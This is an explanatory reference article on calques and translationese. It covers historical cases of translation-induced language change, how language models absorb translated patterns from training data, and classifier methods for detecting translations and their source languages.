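# Spill-over from source language into target language: are the traces of training text in AI models' writing calques?

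## What are spill-over, calques and translationese?

Translation turns a text in one language, the source language, into a text in another, the target language. Because the translator works with the source text in view, its vocabulary, grammar and word order can slip into the translation. Linguists call this interference, and spill-over is a plainer word for it. Much of it is merely awkward, but some has lasted and enriched the target language. The English phrase "goes without saying", for example, is a word-for-word copy of the French *ça va sans dire*.

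Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from huge collections of text that include many translations, often made by machines. Researchers have found that the models' writing can resemble translated text even when nobody has asked for a translation. The terms for describing this resemblance come from both linguistics and machine learning.

### Calques and loanwords

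A calque is an expression or construction that speakers copy from another language but build from their own language's words. The English word "loanword", for example, is a calque of the German *Lehnwort*. A loanword is a word taken directly from another language, as English took *café* and *calque* from French. Haspelmath, in *Lexical borrowing*, classes loanwords as material borrowing, which copies a form together with its meaning, and calques as structural borrowing, which copies only a pattern. Loanwords also tend to lose their internal structure. Russian took *buterbrod*, "sandwich", from the German for "butter bread", but Russian speakers cannot break it into parts because no other Russian word contains *buter* or *brod*. They could do so with a calque, because its parts would be Russian.

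Calques differ in what they copy. A loan translation copies the make-up of a word, piece by piece. German speakers modelled *Wolkenkratzer*, literally "cloud scraper", on the English "skyscraper", and the change from sky to cloud shows that the copy need not be exact. A semantic loan copies only a meaning. French *souris* already meant the animal when speakers extended it to the computer mouse, following English, and the word itself did not change at all. (Haspelmath keeps the name calque for loan translations and lists semantic loans beside them; other classifications count both as calques.)

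A phraseological calque copies a whole idiom, as "it goes without saying" does. A syntactic calque copies a grammatical construction. The linguist Shapiro's (2013) example is "it's OK by me", where English would otherwise have "with me". He traces the "by" to Yiddish *bei* and thinks it probably reached American English through the song "Bei Mir Bistu Shein", a worldwide hit for the Andrews Sisters in 1937.

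All of these are established calques, meaning that speakers use them as normal expressions when they are not translating. Most literal renderings never become established. In an example from *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026), a machine translation system rendered "It's got good bones", said of a house, as *Den har bra ben*. This copies the idiom word for word and loses its meaning, since Swedish has no such idiom. "It goes without saying" must once have been a new literal rendering too. The translation scholars Vinay and Darbelnet observe that many fixed calques become an integral part of the language over time, and Höder's *A tentative typology of translation-induced language change* treats translation as a source of language change in its own right. Haspelmath reserves the word "borrowing" for a change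 that a speech community has completed, and one person's innovation only begins that change.

Because a calque contains no foreign material, its origin is hard to prove. Two languages may have inherited the same expression or developed it separately. In *Phraseology in a cross-linguistic perspective*, Andersen used dictionaries and dated collections of text to check two Norwegian phrases that look like copies from English. The evidence supported borrowing for *i et nøtteskall*, "in a nutshell". The English phrase is on record from 1822, and the oldest Norwegian example he found in newspapers is from 1922. The evidence did not support borrowing for *tingen er at*, "the thing is that", because both languages used the phrase in the eighteenth century, long before English had much influence on Norwegian. Andersen calls the tendency to believe that everything comes from English the "Anglicism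 illusion". There is a similar risk of wrongly attributing a model's phrasing to its training text.

### Translationese

Much of the difference between translated text and native text (text originally written in the same language) lies in how often ordinary words and constructions occur. These statistical differences are harder for a reader to notice than a calque. The Swedish linguist Martin Gellerstam named them translationese in 1986.

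Kunz and colleagues repeat Gellerstam's classic example. English often pairs an adjective with a general noun, as in "a silly thing happened". Swedish more often uses a pronoun, as in *något fånigt hände* ("something silly happened"). The literal translation, *en fånig sak hände*, is possible Swedish, and a reader might not notice a single instance, but such noun constructions are more common in translations from English than in texts originally written in Swedish.

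Translationese is therefore not proof of bad translation. In *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*, Kunilovskaya (2026) describes it as largely independent of quality and suggests that a text entirely free of it may be an adaptation rather than a translation. She hypothesizes that translators under heavy mental load put accuracy ahead of natural phrasing, but this only partly explained the data.

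Some of these features come from the act of translating as such, whatever the source language. *Found in Translation* (2017) lists three tendencies that translation scholars have proposed:

- simplification, which makes complex structures simpler
- standardization, which follows the norms of the target language more closely than native writers do
- explicitation, which spells out what the source text left implicit.

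*On the Similarities Between Native, Non-native and Translated Texts* (Rabinovich, Nisioi and colleagues, 2016) looked for general effects of this kind in English texts from the European Parliament. "Moreover" was about four times as frequent in the translations as in speeches by native speakers, and "in addition" twice as frequent, which fits explicitation. "Make sure" was five times as frequent in the native speeches. Highly fluent non-native speakers shared several of the translators' habits, including a narrower vocabulary. This suggests that the strain of handling two languages at once may be a cause, though scholars still disagree about whether any of these tendencies is universal.

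Other features, including interference, depend on the particular source language. In the same Parliament texts, sequences such as "it has been" are very common in translations from Finnish and Danish and much rarer in translations from Portuguese and Greek. Since all of these texts are translations into English, the act of translating cannot explain the difference. Source-specific patterns are regular enough that a program can often identify the source language from the translation alone.

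A calque copies a foreign expression, so only source-specific effects can produce one. A translator who adds "moreover" to make an argument clearer need not be copying any foreign expression. Rendering "a silly thing" in Swedish as *en fånig sak* does follow an English pattern, but it is a calque only in a loose sense, because Swedish already had the construction and English influence only made it more common. Interference is therefore broader than calquing, since it includes both new expressions based on foreign models and changes in how often writers use existing ones.

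### How a language model picks up the habits of its text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Developers usually train such a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large corpus, mostly text from the web. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) notes that the pretraining data of leading models probably contains a large share of machine-translated text, especially in languages with little text online. Next, in instruction tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. Few languages have large native collections of such examples, so developers often use translated ones.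 In preference training, people or other models rate competing answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the higher-rated kind.

The link between a corpus and a model's output comes from the way pretraining scores predictions. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so confident wrong guesses cost the most. Suppose a certain context continues with word A in a share f of cases and with word B in the rest, and that the model gives A the probability q. The average penalty is then

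L(q) = −f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q).

Its derivative is zero at q = f, which is the minimum, so the model does best when it matches the frequency in the corpus.

Suppose, for illustration, that native Swedish writers use the "silly thing" construction in 10% of the places where it would fit, and translators from English use it in 40%. If the corpus draws equally on both, the overall rate is 25%. A model that reproduces this rate will use the construction two and a half times as often as native writers do, even when it is not working from an English text.

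Real models learn frequencies that depend on context, so a model may use a translated style mostly in kinds of text that are often translations. Some settings for generating text favour the most likely token, which makes common phrasings even more common. Preference training optimises for ratings, and can make a phrasing more or less common than it was in the training corpus.

Researchers use the same probabilities to test what a model has learned. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ P(word | context), so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. Perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal of a text, measures how badly the model predicts that text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. If a model trained on translations has a higher perplexity on native text than one trained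 on native text, it has learned a somewhat different version of the language.

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, such as grammatical correctness or, more loosely, idiomatic phrasing. For the English "Let's go", Kunz and colleagues compare the literal Swedish *Låt oss gå*, "let us go", with the more idiomatic *Nu går vi*, roughly "now we go". If a model gives the three words of the literal version probabilities of 1/10, 1/2 and 1/5, their product is 1/100, and the perplexity is the cube root of 100, about 4.6. If the product for the idiomatic version is 1/500, its perplexity is about 7.9, so the model gives the literal wording a higher probability. Without this averaging over words, a longer sentence would nearly always score worse. The result for a single pair can depend on how common one word is, so researchers count results over hundreds of pairs.

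### Two questions about the traces

*An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) examines whether text that a model writes directly in German, Spanish or another language resembles translationese. It includes English because a quirk that appears in every language may belong to machine writing in general. A recurring feature of a model's output is a trace if researchers can attribute it to the model's training text. Resemblance to translationese is not enough to show this, because the way a model processes languages internally might also produce translation-like text.

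Some traces of training text in a model's writing follow a foreign pattern in native words, as calques do. But unlike a translator, a model writing directly in Swedish has no source text to copy from. Many traces may also be changes in how often existing expressions are used, rather than new expressions, and a calque becomes established only when a community of speakers takes it up.

The other question is whether the traces matter beyond style. They may be drift, a shift in how often a model uses certain words and structures, such as writing *en fånig sak* too often, with no effect on what it says or does. They may also be signs of hidden influence, where the source of the training text affects a model's meanings, judgements or behaviour in ways a reader cannot see. A semantic loan comes close to this, since the word looks the same whichever meaning it has. A more serious case would be a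 model that answers a Swedish tenant's question in faultless Swedish while assuming American housing law.

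## How does a translator's calque become part of a language?

A translator who copies a foreign pattern into a text usually changes nothing beyond that text. The pattern becomes part of the language only if readers see it often enough to start using it themselves, and if people who know nothing of the source language eventually use it too.

In *Languages in Contact* (1953), the linguist Uriel Weinreich distinguished interference in speech, where a calque begins, from interference in language, where it becomes established. Interference in speech happens each time a bilingual person lets a pattern from one language into another, and it depends on that person's knowledge of both. Interference in language consists of patterns that bilinguals have repeated until they became habits of the community, so that monolinguals use them too. Weinreich compared the first to sand carried along by a stream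 and the second to sand that has settled on the bed of a lake.

Whether a calque becomes part of a language depends partly on how readily readers accept foreign patterns. Gideon Toury's *Descriptive Translation Studies and Beyond* (1995) proposed a law of interference, which holds that features of the source text tend to pass into the translation. This interference can break the target language's norms or just make translators use an existing feature more often, as with the Swedish "silly thing" construction. Toury added that communities tend to tolerate more interference when the source language has high prestige, especially if their own language is small or weak. Prestige has to be measured independently, because inferring it from a community's tolerance of foreign patterns would make the explanation circular.

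McLaughlin (2011), in *Tradurre/Tradire*, adds that syntax tends to cross over only where translators stay close to the original, and that a language without a settled standard absorbs more foreign syntax than one with firm rules. Journalists at international news agencies now translate large amounts of English, and they work so fast that they stay close to it. English forms most of its passives with "be", as in "the book was read". French has the same construction, *le livre a été lu*, but also uses several others, such as the reflexive *ce livre se lit vite*, "this book reads quickly". In the translated news that McLaughlin examined, 97% of the passives were of the English type, which she judges to be much more than in untranslated news. She thinks such translation is unlikely to introduce wholly new constructions, because the French norm is strong and an obviously foreign sentence would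 damage an agency's reputation for accuracy. French journalists plausibly also write this way when they aren't translating, but the 97% figure covers only translations, so it doesn't prove this.

### Constructions from Latin and Hebrew

Earlier translators worked into languages whose written norms were still forming, and those languages did adopt whole constructions from the source languages. Renaissance French writers imitated the Latin ablative absolute, a participle phrase that is grammatically separate from the rest of the sentence, as in *la lettre lue*, "the letter having been read". McLaughlin links such borrowing to the growing authority of the classics, which made translators more literal. Nicole Oresme, who translated Aristotle's *Ethics* into French around 1370, explained that he did not dare move far from the text in case he missed its meaning.

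English adopted some calques from its Bibles but not others. William Tyndale's Pentateuch of 1530 was the first in English translated directly from Hebrew, and the King James Bible of 1611 drew on it. *How Hebrew Helped to Create the English Language* (Glinert, 2017) recounts Tyndale's reply to critics who thought English too rude for the task: the properties of Hebrew "agree a thousand times more with the English than with the Latin". Hebrew can express a superlative by repeating a noun, and English Bibles copied this in "king of kings", "song of songs" and "vanity of vanities", which English speakers still understand and use. But they never took up another Hebrew pattern from the same Bible, "God saw the light, that it was good", and went on saying "saw that the light was good". Both patterns had the same prestige and the same readers, so prestige and readership cannot be enough to make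 a calque part of the language.

English writers used the construction "noun + of + noun" long before Tyndale, so he can at most have made it more common. The course page *Englishing the Word of God* reports his biographer David Daniell's view that Tyndale took it from Hebrew, writing "the Book of Moses" instead of "Moses' Book". But the fourteenth-century Wycliffite Bible, translated from Latin, already had "kyng of kyngis", a Hebrew superlative that had reached English through Latin.

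A borrowed construction may also become established only in writing. In the late Middle Ages, writers at Vadstena Abbey translated many Latin religious works into Swedish. Kalm (2022), in *The emergence of adverbial infinitives in Swedish*, notes that many of their Latin-inspired constructions survived through the Bible translations of the Reformation. Höder, in *Converging languages, diverging varieties*, traces new kinds of relative clause in these texts to Latin. He argues that they affected only written Swedish, which began to diverge from the spoken language. For medieval English, *Travelling the paths of discourse traditions* attributes only some innovations directly to a single translation, and most to writers' attempts to follow the conventions of particular kinds of Latin or French text.

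### Latvian and the Italian of dubbed films

Latvian is a small language that has recently taken in translations on a very large scale. During the Soviet occupation, most translated books came from Russian. In 1985, 140 were translated from Russian and 9 from English. In 2007, sixteen years after independence, 481 were translated from English and 89 from Russian. Veisbergs (2009), in *Translation Language*, estimates that translations make up about 70% of the texts an average speaker in Latvia consumes, but does not explain how he reached the figure. Books are a small part of these translations, which also include news, EU law, subtitles, instructions and food labels.

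The Latvian name for the polar bear has changed with the dominant language. Speakers first used *leduslācis*, "ice bear", after German *Eisbär*, then *baltais lācis*, "white bear", after Russian, and now *polārlācis*, after English. Existing words have also changed meaning. *Klasificēts*, "classified", used to mean "arranged" and now almost always means "secret". *Pārdot*, "to sell", is now used for ideas as well as goods, which can cause misunderstanding because it also means "betray". Many international words in Latvian once had the same meanings as their Russian counterparts and now have those of the English ones.

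Some patterns have clearly spread beyond the translations in which they began. Latvian had no tradition of blends, words such as "motel" that fuse parts of two others. The first ones were copies of English words, but Latvian speakers have since adopted the method and now make their own. *Mēstule* ("spam"), for example, fuses *mēslu vēstule* ("junk letter") and is not copied from an English blend. English can also influence Latvian without translators. Hyphenated phrases modelled on English ones such as "on-the-spot creations" seem to have appeared in original Latvian writing from the start, since translators usually did not reproduce them.

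Veisbergs concludes that most original texts now share many traits of translations. A Latvian who writes an encyclopedia entry on pagodas will probably consult foreign reference works, and two computer experts chatting in their own language may produce more interference than a careful translator. He suggests that an unaffected speaker would have to be a monolingual who dealt mainly with other monolinguals and had no access to modern media. If translations have already changed native text, comparing the two will understate the influence of translation. But Veisbergs collected examples and did not compare rates in matched sets of texts, and he expects that some of his "genuine" Latvian texts are unmarked translations.

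Italians call the language of dubbed films and television *doppiaggese*, or "dubbese". Its writers must fit their lines to the actors' lip movements, which can favour words that resemble the English. *Realizzare*, "to make real", has taken on the English meaning of "realize", which Italian otherwise expresses as *rendersi conto*. Dubbing writers also translate "absolutely" as *assolutamente sì* instead of *certamente*, even when the lip movements do not require it. The phrase has spread to unscripted talk, and a contestant on the Italian version of *Big Brother* became known for overusing it. Comedians parody dubbese, yet many speakers no longer notice where such expressions came from. These individual examples show that phrases from dubbing can enter ordinary speech, but not how often this happens.

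Some translators' habits don't copy anything in the source language. In the Italian version of the film *Born Yesterday*, one count of relative clauses found 187 subjunctives and only 2 indicatives. English rarely uses the subjunctive, so the dubbing writers were probably overdoing what they took to be correct Italian. Renaissance French translators often used two near-synonyms for one Latin word, partly to explain new terms, and other French writers then adopted the pairs as a fashion.

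### Did English change German writing?

Researchers at the University of Hamburg tried to measure such effects systematically in a project called "Covert Translation". A covert translation is one that reads like an original, because the translator has adapted it to the conventions of the target culture. House (2006), in *Covert Translation, Language Contact, Variation and Change*, calls this adaptation a "cultural filter". She led the project and suspected that the prestige of English was weakening the filter, so that English conventions would enter German translations and then German originals. Her four hypotheses were that German texts would

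- involve readers more directly
- leave more for readers to infer
- pack information less densely
- bring together the parts of the sentence frame that German word order usually keeps apart.

The researchers compared three sets of popular science articles: English originals, their German translations, and German originals. The texts came from 1978–1982 and 1999–2002 and totalled about 500,000 words. If translation drives a change in German, the change should appear first in the translations and later in the German originals.

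The initial close readings confirmed none of the four hypotheses, although the newest texts showed some signs of change. Later word counts showed that words referring to the writer or reader, such as "I" and "you", doubled in both the translations and the German originals. Linking words such as *dazu* and *dafür* became more common in the originals but hardly changed in the translations. House's team found no equivalent influence of English in translations into French and Spanish.

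Becher, House and Kranich, in *Convergence and divergence of communicative norms through language contact in translation*, found movement towards English in sentences that begin with *aber* or *doch*, both meaning "but", but not in the use of modal verbs. In *How translations from English shape the genre of popular scientific writing*, the same researchers described a general two-step path from translations to German originals. The project's later, more cautious summary reported only one case in which English conventions had spread to untranslated German, and described the influence of translation as marginal in popular science.

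Bisiada (2016), in *Structural effects of English–German language contact in translation on concessive constructions*, repeated the test with business articles from 1982/83 and 2008. The share of cases in which translators rendered "although" and similar words with a subordinate clause, such as one with *obwohl*, fell from 63% to 43%. To see whether editors were responsible, he compared unedited manuscripts with the published versions and found that editors had changed the type of clause in only 2 of 75 cases. The translators' new habit had not spread to articles first written in German, where conjunctions such as *obwohl* rose from 35 to 52 per 100,000 words.

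Sentences beginning with *aber* or *doch* followed a different course, as Bisiada's counts show:

| Occurrences per 100,000 words | 1982/83 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| "But" at the start of a sentence in the English articles | 61.9 | 57.4 |
| *Aber* or *doch* at the start of a sentence, as a translation of that "but" | 35.2 | 40.5 |
| *Aber* or *doch* at the start of a sentence in articles first written in German | 19.9 | 122.3 |

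The translations were further along in this change in 1982/83, which Bisiada takes as support for the view that translation influenced it. But by 2008 German authors began sentences with *aber* or *doch* about twice as often as the English authors began them with "but". The counts are not strictly comparable, since the German words can also correspond to "yet" or "however". Even so, one would not expect such a large difference if the German authors were only imitating English.

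### Why native change is hard to rule out

Other explanations also fit the German figures. Many German authors read English, so they could have picked up the pattern directly from English rather than from translations, and Bisiada accepts that this kind of comparison cannot separate the two. Magazines may also have become more conversational for reasons unrelated to English. Veisbergs has the same difficulty with the Latvian press, whose more colloquial style could reflect either English conventions or a more democratic society.

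Swedish infinitive phrases such as *utan att fråga*, "without asking", which Kalm studied, may also have developed independently. Old Swedish had such phrases only for expressing purpose. The others appeared from the late seventeenth century onward, when Swedish was in contact with High German and French, which both have similar phrases. The traditional dialect Övdalian does not use them, which supports Kalm's view that they began in standard written Swedish. But he also cites research on Spanish, Portuguese and Romanian, which developed such phrases independently of one another and in the same order, first for purpose, then for "without", and then for time. Swedish might have developed them in a similar way without outside influence, or contact might have sped up a change that was already likely.

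Stronger evidence would show the pattern appearing in translations before it appears in originals, spreading furthest in the genres with the most translation, and remaining rare among writers who have little contact with the source language. Heavy translation can also have little effect on a language. Twentieth-century Afrikaans and South African English show only limited evidence of change through translation, apparently because translators knew the norms of the target language well and followed them.

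### Enrichment or damage?

Some writers have wanted translation to change their language. The French poet Jacques Peletier argued in 1555 that good translations could greatly enrich French by bringing in fine Latin and Greek expressions. The German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher gave the best-known defence of foreign-sounding translation in his 1813 lecture *On the Different Methods of Translating*. He said a translator can move either the reader towards the author or the author towards the reader, and he preferred to move the reader.

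Schleiermacher's reason was that people think in and through a particular language, so a Greek author who reads as though he had written in German has lost part of what he thought. He therefore wanted translations to keep a foreign tone, and he thought German would develop its full powers only through wide contact with foreign works. For this to work, he said, people must translate on a large scale, so that readers learn to recognize different kinds of foreignness and do not just find every translation odd.

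Walter Benjamin went further in *The Task of the Translator* (1923), his preface to his own German versions of Baudelaire. He did not think the essential purpose of literary translation was to pass on information. He thought languages complement one another in how they mean things, and that a translator can show this by following the foreign syntax closely. He quoted Rudolf Pannwitz's complaint that German translators turned Greek and English into German when they should have turned German into Greek and English. But he also thought that in Hölderlin's extremely literal translations of Sophocles, which he admired, the meaning was in danger of disappearing altogether.

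Both men were defending a deliberate choice in serious literature. Their defence does not automatically extend to a news translator in a hurry or a dubbing writer matching lip movements, because neither makes such a choice, although an accidental calque may still be useful.

Purists object that foreign patterns displace native ones and make the language harder to understand. In 1529 the French writer Geoffroy Tory mocked learned authors with a sentence in absurdly Latinized French, and Rabelais used the same joke. But calques can also replace loanwords, so a purist who objects mainly to foreign-looking words can welcome them. *The variation of calques in European languages* (Rodríguez González and Knospe, 2019) describes how the German purist Dunger published German equivalents for 84 English football terms around 1900. Most are still standard in Germany. A purist who wants to preserve native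 ways of putting things has more reason to worry about calques than about loanwords, since speakers are less likely to notice calques.

This dispute is partly a factual one about whether the new pattern adds a choice or removes one. Blends gave Latvian speakers a previously unused way to form words. But the new sense of *klasificēts* has almost replaced the old one, and the translated French news reports use almost only one kind of passive. Veisbergs thinks that English has, on balance, activated possibilities that Latvian already had.

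### Five tests for an established calque

These cases suggest five tests. They are this reference's own synthesis, and linguists have no standard list of this kind.

1. There is an identifiable source pattern. "Song of songs" has one in Hebrew. The surplus subjunctives of Italian dubbing have none in English, so they are not calques.
2. The expression consists of native material. Loanwords that speakers already used, such as *klasificēts*, can count as native here, because only the meaning is new.
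3. People use it when no source text is present, which is also the usual situation of a language model. *Assolutamente sì* passes because Italians say it in unscripted talk. The French passives do not yet pass, because McLaughlin's figure comes only from translations.
4. A community accepts it. The community may be limited to one genre or to the written language, as with the Latin-inspired relative clauses of Old Swedish. Complaints do not count against acceptance if people keep using the expression.
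5. For a claim of enrichment only, there is a gain in expression. The new pattern should let people say something that they could not say before, or say it more briefly or precisely. An established calque can fail this test and still be part of the language.

The tests suit new expressions better than changes in frequency. German sentences that begin with *doch* easily pass the tests of native material, independent use and acceptance. The test of a source pattern is harder to apply, because German writers already had the construction and only its sudden popularity needs explaining. Attributing that popularity to English requires evidence from dates, rates of use and comparisons with writers who had less exposure to English, because a resemblance to English is not enough.

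## How can the source language be detected in a translated text?

Most traces of a source language are changes in how often certain features appear, so researchers look for them by counting. They train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on texts whose origin they know, and then test it on other texts. Telling translations from native text is easier than identifying the language they were translated from.

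Programs can tell translations from original texts better than most readers can. In *A new approach to the study of translationese*, Baroni and Bernardini (2006) trained classifiers on Italian articles about geopolitics, and the classifiers sorted 86.7% of the texts correctly. Ten people, five of them professional translators, did much worse on average at the same task.

### Training a classifier

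Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, used speeches from the European Parliament. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They collected speeches first given in English, and English translations of speeches given in Finnish, French, German, Italian and Spanish.
2. They cut the text into chunks of about 2,000 words and used 1,000 translated and 1,000 original chunks.
3. In each chunk they counted 300 function words, which are words such as "the", "of" and "therefore" that do grammatical work and reveal little about the topic. Each chunk thus became a list of 300 frequencies.
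4. They trained a classifier on nine tenths of the chunks and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times so that every chunk served once as a test.

Training consists of finding a weight for each word. To classify a new chunk, the program multiplies each frequency x by its weight w and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₀x₃₀₀

Words more common in translations tend to get positive weights, and words more common in originals tend to get negative ones. The constant b sets the dividing line so that a score above zero means "translated". The classifier labeled 96.7% of the chunks correctly.

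That figure applies to a collection in which half of the texts are translations. If only one text in ten were a translation, and the classifier made errors at the same rate on translations and originals, about a quarter of the texts it labelled as translations would be originals.

### Why one phrase is weak evidence

Gellerstam's Swedish example, the "silly thing" construction, shows why a classifier needs so many counts. With made-up numbers, let this pattern occur 4 times per 10,000 words in translations from English and twice in originals. A chunk of 2,000 words then contains it 0.8 times on average if it is a translation and 0.4 times if it is an original. If the occurrences fall at random, the probability of finding exactly k of them, when the average is m, is

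P(k) = mᵏ e⁻ᵐ / k!

This gives the following probabilities for a single chunk:

| Times the pattern occurs | Probability in a translation | Probability in an original | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 67% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 36% | 27% | 1.34 |
| 2 | 14% | 5% | 2.68 |
| 3 or more | 5% | 1% | about 6 |

Nearly half of the translated chunks do not contain the pattern. If half of all chunks are translations, finding the pattern once raises the probability that a chunk is translated from 50% to only 57%. The best rule based on this pattern alone, labeling a chunk as translated whenever the pattern occurs, is right 61% of the time.

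Suppose there are 30 such patterns, all equally rare, twice as common in translations, and independent of one another. On average, a translated chunk contains 24 occurrences and an original chunk contains 12. Labelling every chunk with 18 or more occurrences as a translation is right about 92% of the time. With 100 such patterns, the best rule is right more than 99% of the time. Longer texts help in the same way, because counting one pattern over 60,000 words gives as much information as counting 30 patterns over 2,000.

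In practice, classifiers gain less from each extra feature than this calculation suggests, because patterns in real text are not independent. A writer who uses "the room of the guest" has one less occasion to use "the guest's room", so counting the second phrase adds little to counting the first.

### Which features work best

Volansky, in *On the Features of Translationese*, tested different kinds of features separately. Valentini and colleagues, who later reused many of them, list these accuracies from the version published in 2015:

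| Feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average sentence length | 65% |
| Average word length | 66% |
| Type-token ratio | 72% |
| Individual pronouns | 77% |
| Punctuation | 81% |
| Single parts of speech | 90% |
| Function words | 96% |
| Sequences of two parts of speech | 97% |
| Sequences of three parts of speech | 98% |
| Function words in context | 100% |

The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so a repetitive text has a low ratio. The ratio falls as texts get longer, so researchers have to compare texts of similar length. They use it, like average sentence length, to test the idea that translators simplify, but by itself it is a fairly poor guide.

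Sequences of parts of speech capture word order and grammar. A program labels every word as a noun, verb, article and so on, then counts the sequences. "The old house" and "a silly thing" both count as article, adjective, noun. Because the program counts labels instead of words, the text's topic affects the result less. "Function words in context" are three-word sequences that keep at least two function words and may replace the third word with its part of speech, as in "the", noun, "of".

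The most accurate features are also the most numerous. Average sentence length gives one number per chunk, while sequences of three parts of speech give hundreds. The table therefore doesn't show that translators change sentence length less than grammar, since a single number would be less accurate than hundreds in any case.

Using features of this kind, Valentini and colleagues recently trained classifiers that scored more than 99% on human translations into German, Spanish, Greek and English, and 87.5% on translations into Pashto. The Pashto samples were only ten sentences long and came from a much smaller collection, which could explain the lower score even if people translate into Pashto no differently. The team then applied the same classifiers to text that language models write directly.

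### Identifying the source language

Koppel and Ordan's classifier identified which of the five languages a text was translated from with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Most of its mistakes involved related languages. Of 200 chunks translated from Italian, it misclassified 19 as French and none as Finnish. It identified 192 of the 200 chunks translated from Finnish.

The clues were ordinary words. "Of" was unusually common in translations from French and unusually rare in those from German. Compared with original English, "me" was about a fifth as common in translations from Finnish but more common in translations from German. A classifier trained on translations from Finnish would learn that "me" indicates an original, which would mislead it on translations from German.

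They measured this effect by training a classifier to recognize translations from one language and testing it on translations from another. Between French, Italian and Spanish, the classifier was right 84.5% to 91.5% of the time. When one of the languages was Finnish, accuracy was mostly around 60%, apart from one unexplained result of about 81% for Finnish and German. Much of what separates translations from originals is thus specific to the source language, but some of it is shared. When they kept only the 20 function words that best separated translations in general from originals, accuracy for Finnish rose above 80%. Across all five languages, "therefore" was nearly twice as common in translations as in originals, and "he" was less than half as common.

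*Found in Translation* used the same idea to rebuild a family tree of 17 European languages from English text alone. It measured how often three-part sequences occurred in the translations from each language, joined the two most similar languages, then kept joining the most similar groups until one tree remained. The tree separated the Germanic, Romance and Balto-Slavic languages but got some relationships within these families wrong. Its distance from the accepted tree was 0.35, where 0 means identical, compared with 0.72 for a random tree.

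Connecting words such as "but" and "however" produced a tree that was little better than random, with a distance of 0.63. Yet these words alone separated translations from originals with 86.5% accuracy. So they help identify translations but hardly help identify the source language, as one would expect if translators add them to make arguments clearer.

Traces of the source language remained even after a second translation. The Parliament's speeches were translated into English, then from English into French. A classifier choosing among 14 languages identified the original language of the French versions 49% of the time, compared with 76% for the English versions and 7% for random guessing.

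Some of these traces copy the source language. Germanic languages have many verbs like "turn down", made of a verb and a particle, and such verbs are more common in English translated from them. Other traces cannot be copies. Translators from Balto-Slavic languages, which typically have no articles, use "the" too often. They may be overcompensating for the missing articles. A classifier can use either kind of trace, so correctly identifying a text's source language does not show that the text contains calques.

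### When the classifier learns the topic

A classifier's high accuracy is misleading if the translations and the originals are about different things. Newer classifiers based on neural networks such as BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, learn their own features from the text instead of counting ones researchers have chosen. They are 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the older kind. But researchers found that one that separated German originals from German translations of Spanish speeches relied partly on place names, because the Spanish speakers had talked about places in Spain and the German speakers about places in Germany.

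Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, compare such a classifier to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language. To find out how far topic alone could go, they had a program sort about 42,000 paragraphs into topics without telling it which ones were translations. For each topic they then took the share of whichever group was larger:

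alignment(topic) = max(originals in topic, translations in topic) / all paragraphs in topic

A topic with 75 translations and 25 originals scores 0.75, and an evenly mixed one scores 0.5. The average over all topics, weighted by their size, was 0.62. They call this the "topic floor" and recommend using it instead of 0.5 as the baseline for that collection, because a classifier with 62% accuracy might have learned nothing about translation. Classifiers that score above 90% clearly exceed it. The floor may be too high, since some of the words that define a topic could be real signs of translation.

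Function words avoid most of this problem, but they still vary with the kind of text. Koppel and Ordan repeated their experiment with newspaper articles translated from Greek, Hebrew and Korean. A classifier trained and tested on the newspapers was right 86.3% of the time. One trained on the Parliament speeches classified only 64.8% of the newspaper chunks correctly, and one trained on the newspapers classified only 58.8% of the speeches correctly. Training on both collections raised accuracy to 90.5%. The source languages and the kind of text both changed, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In practice, a classifier needs training material that resembles the texts it will classify.

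### Machine translation

Machine translation systems also leave traces of their own. In *Machine Translationese*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021) trained several systems on Parliament texts and had them translate the same sentences, to compare each system's output with the text it had learned from. The 1,000 most frequent words made up 79.8% of all words in the French training text and between 81.8% and 83.0% in the systems' French output. The share of words outside the top 2,000 fell from 13.6% to less than 12%. The same happened in English.

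Their explanation is that the systems exaggerate whatever is already frequent. If human translators choose one French word in 60% of cases and a synonym in 40%, a system that always picks the most likely option will never use the synonym. This loss of variety does not come from the source language, so it is translationese but not interference.

Professional translators often correct machine output instead of translating from scratch, a practice called post-editing. In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) compared machine translations, post-edited versions and unaided human translations in three collections to see whether features of machine output remain after editing. Post-edited text had a lower type-token ratio than human translation in every language pair, and raw machine output had a lower one still. For subtitles translated from English into German, the ratio was 3.9% lower than in human translation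 after post-editing and 10.9% lower in the raw output.

He measured interference with perplexity. He trained one simple language model on the part-of-speech sequences of the source language and another on those of the target language, and calculated

difference = perplexity under the source model − perplexity under the target model

A small difference means the translation's grammar is relatively close to the source language's. For the same German subtitles, the difference was 18.7% smaller in the raw output than in the human translations, and 6.3% smaller after post-editing. Editors thus removed much, but not all, of the interference.

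The subtitles are an imperfect test because professionals did the post-editing, while volunteers may have produced the human translations. Professionals did both in a collection of Chinese news translated into English, and the post-edited text was again less varied, by 4.8%, and slightly closer to the source in grammar. These differences are averages over whole collections. In an earlier study that Toral cites, neither translation students nor a classifier with 55 features could tell post-edited texts from human translations.

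Better systems have reduced interference more than they have restored variety. In the German subtitles, the perplexity difference was 31% below the human level for the older statistical systems but only 6% below for neural systems. The neural systems were slightly worse in variety.

### Translations by language models

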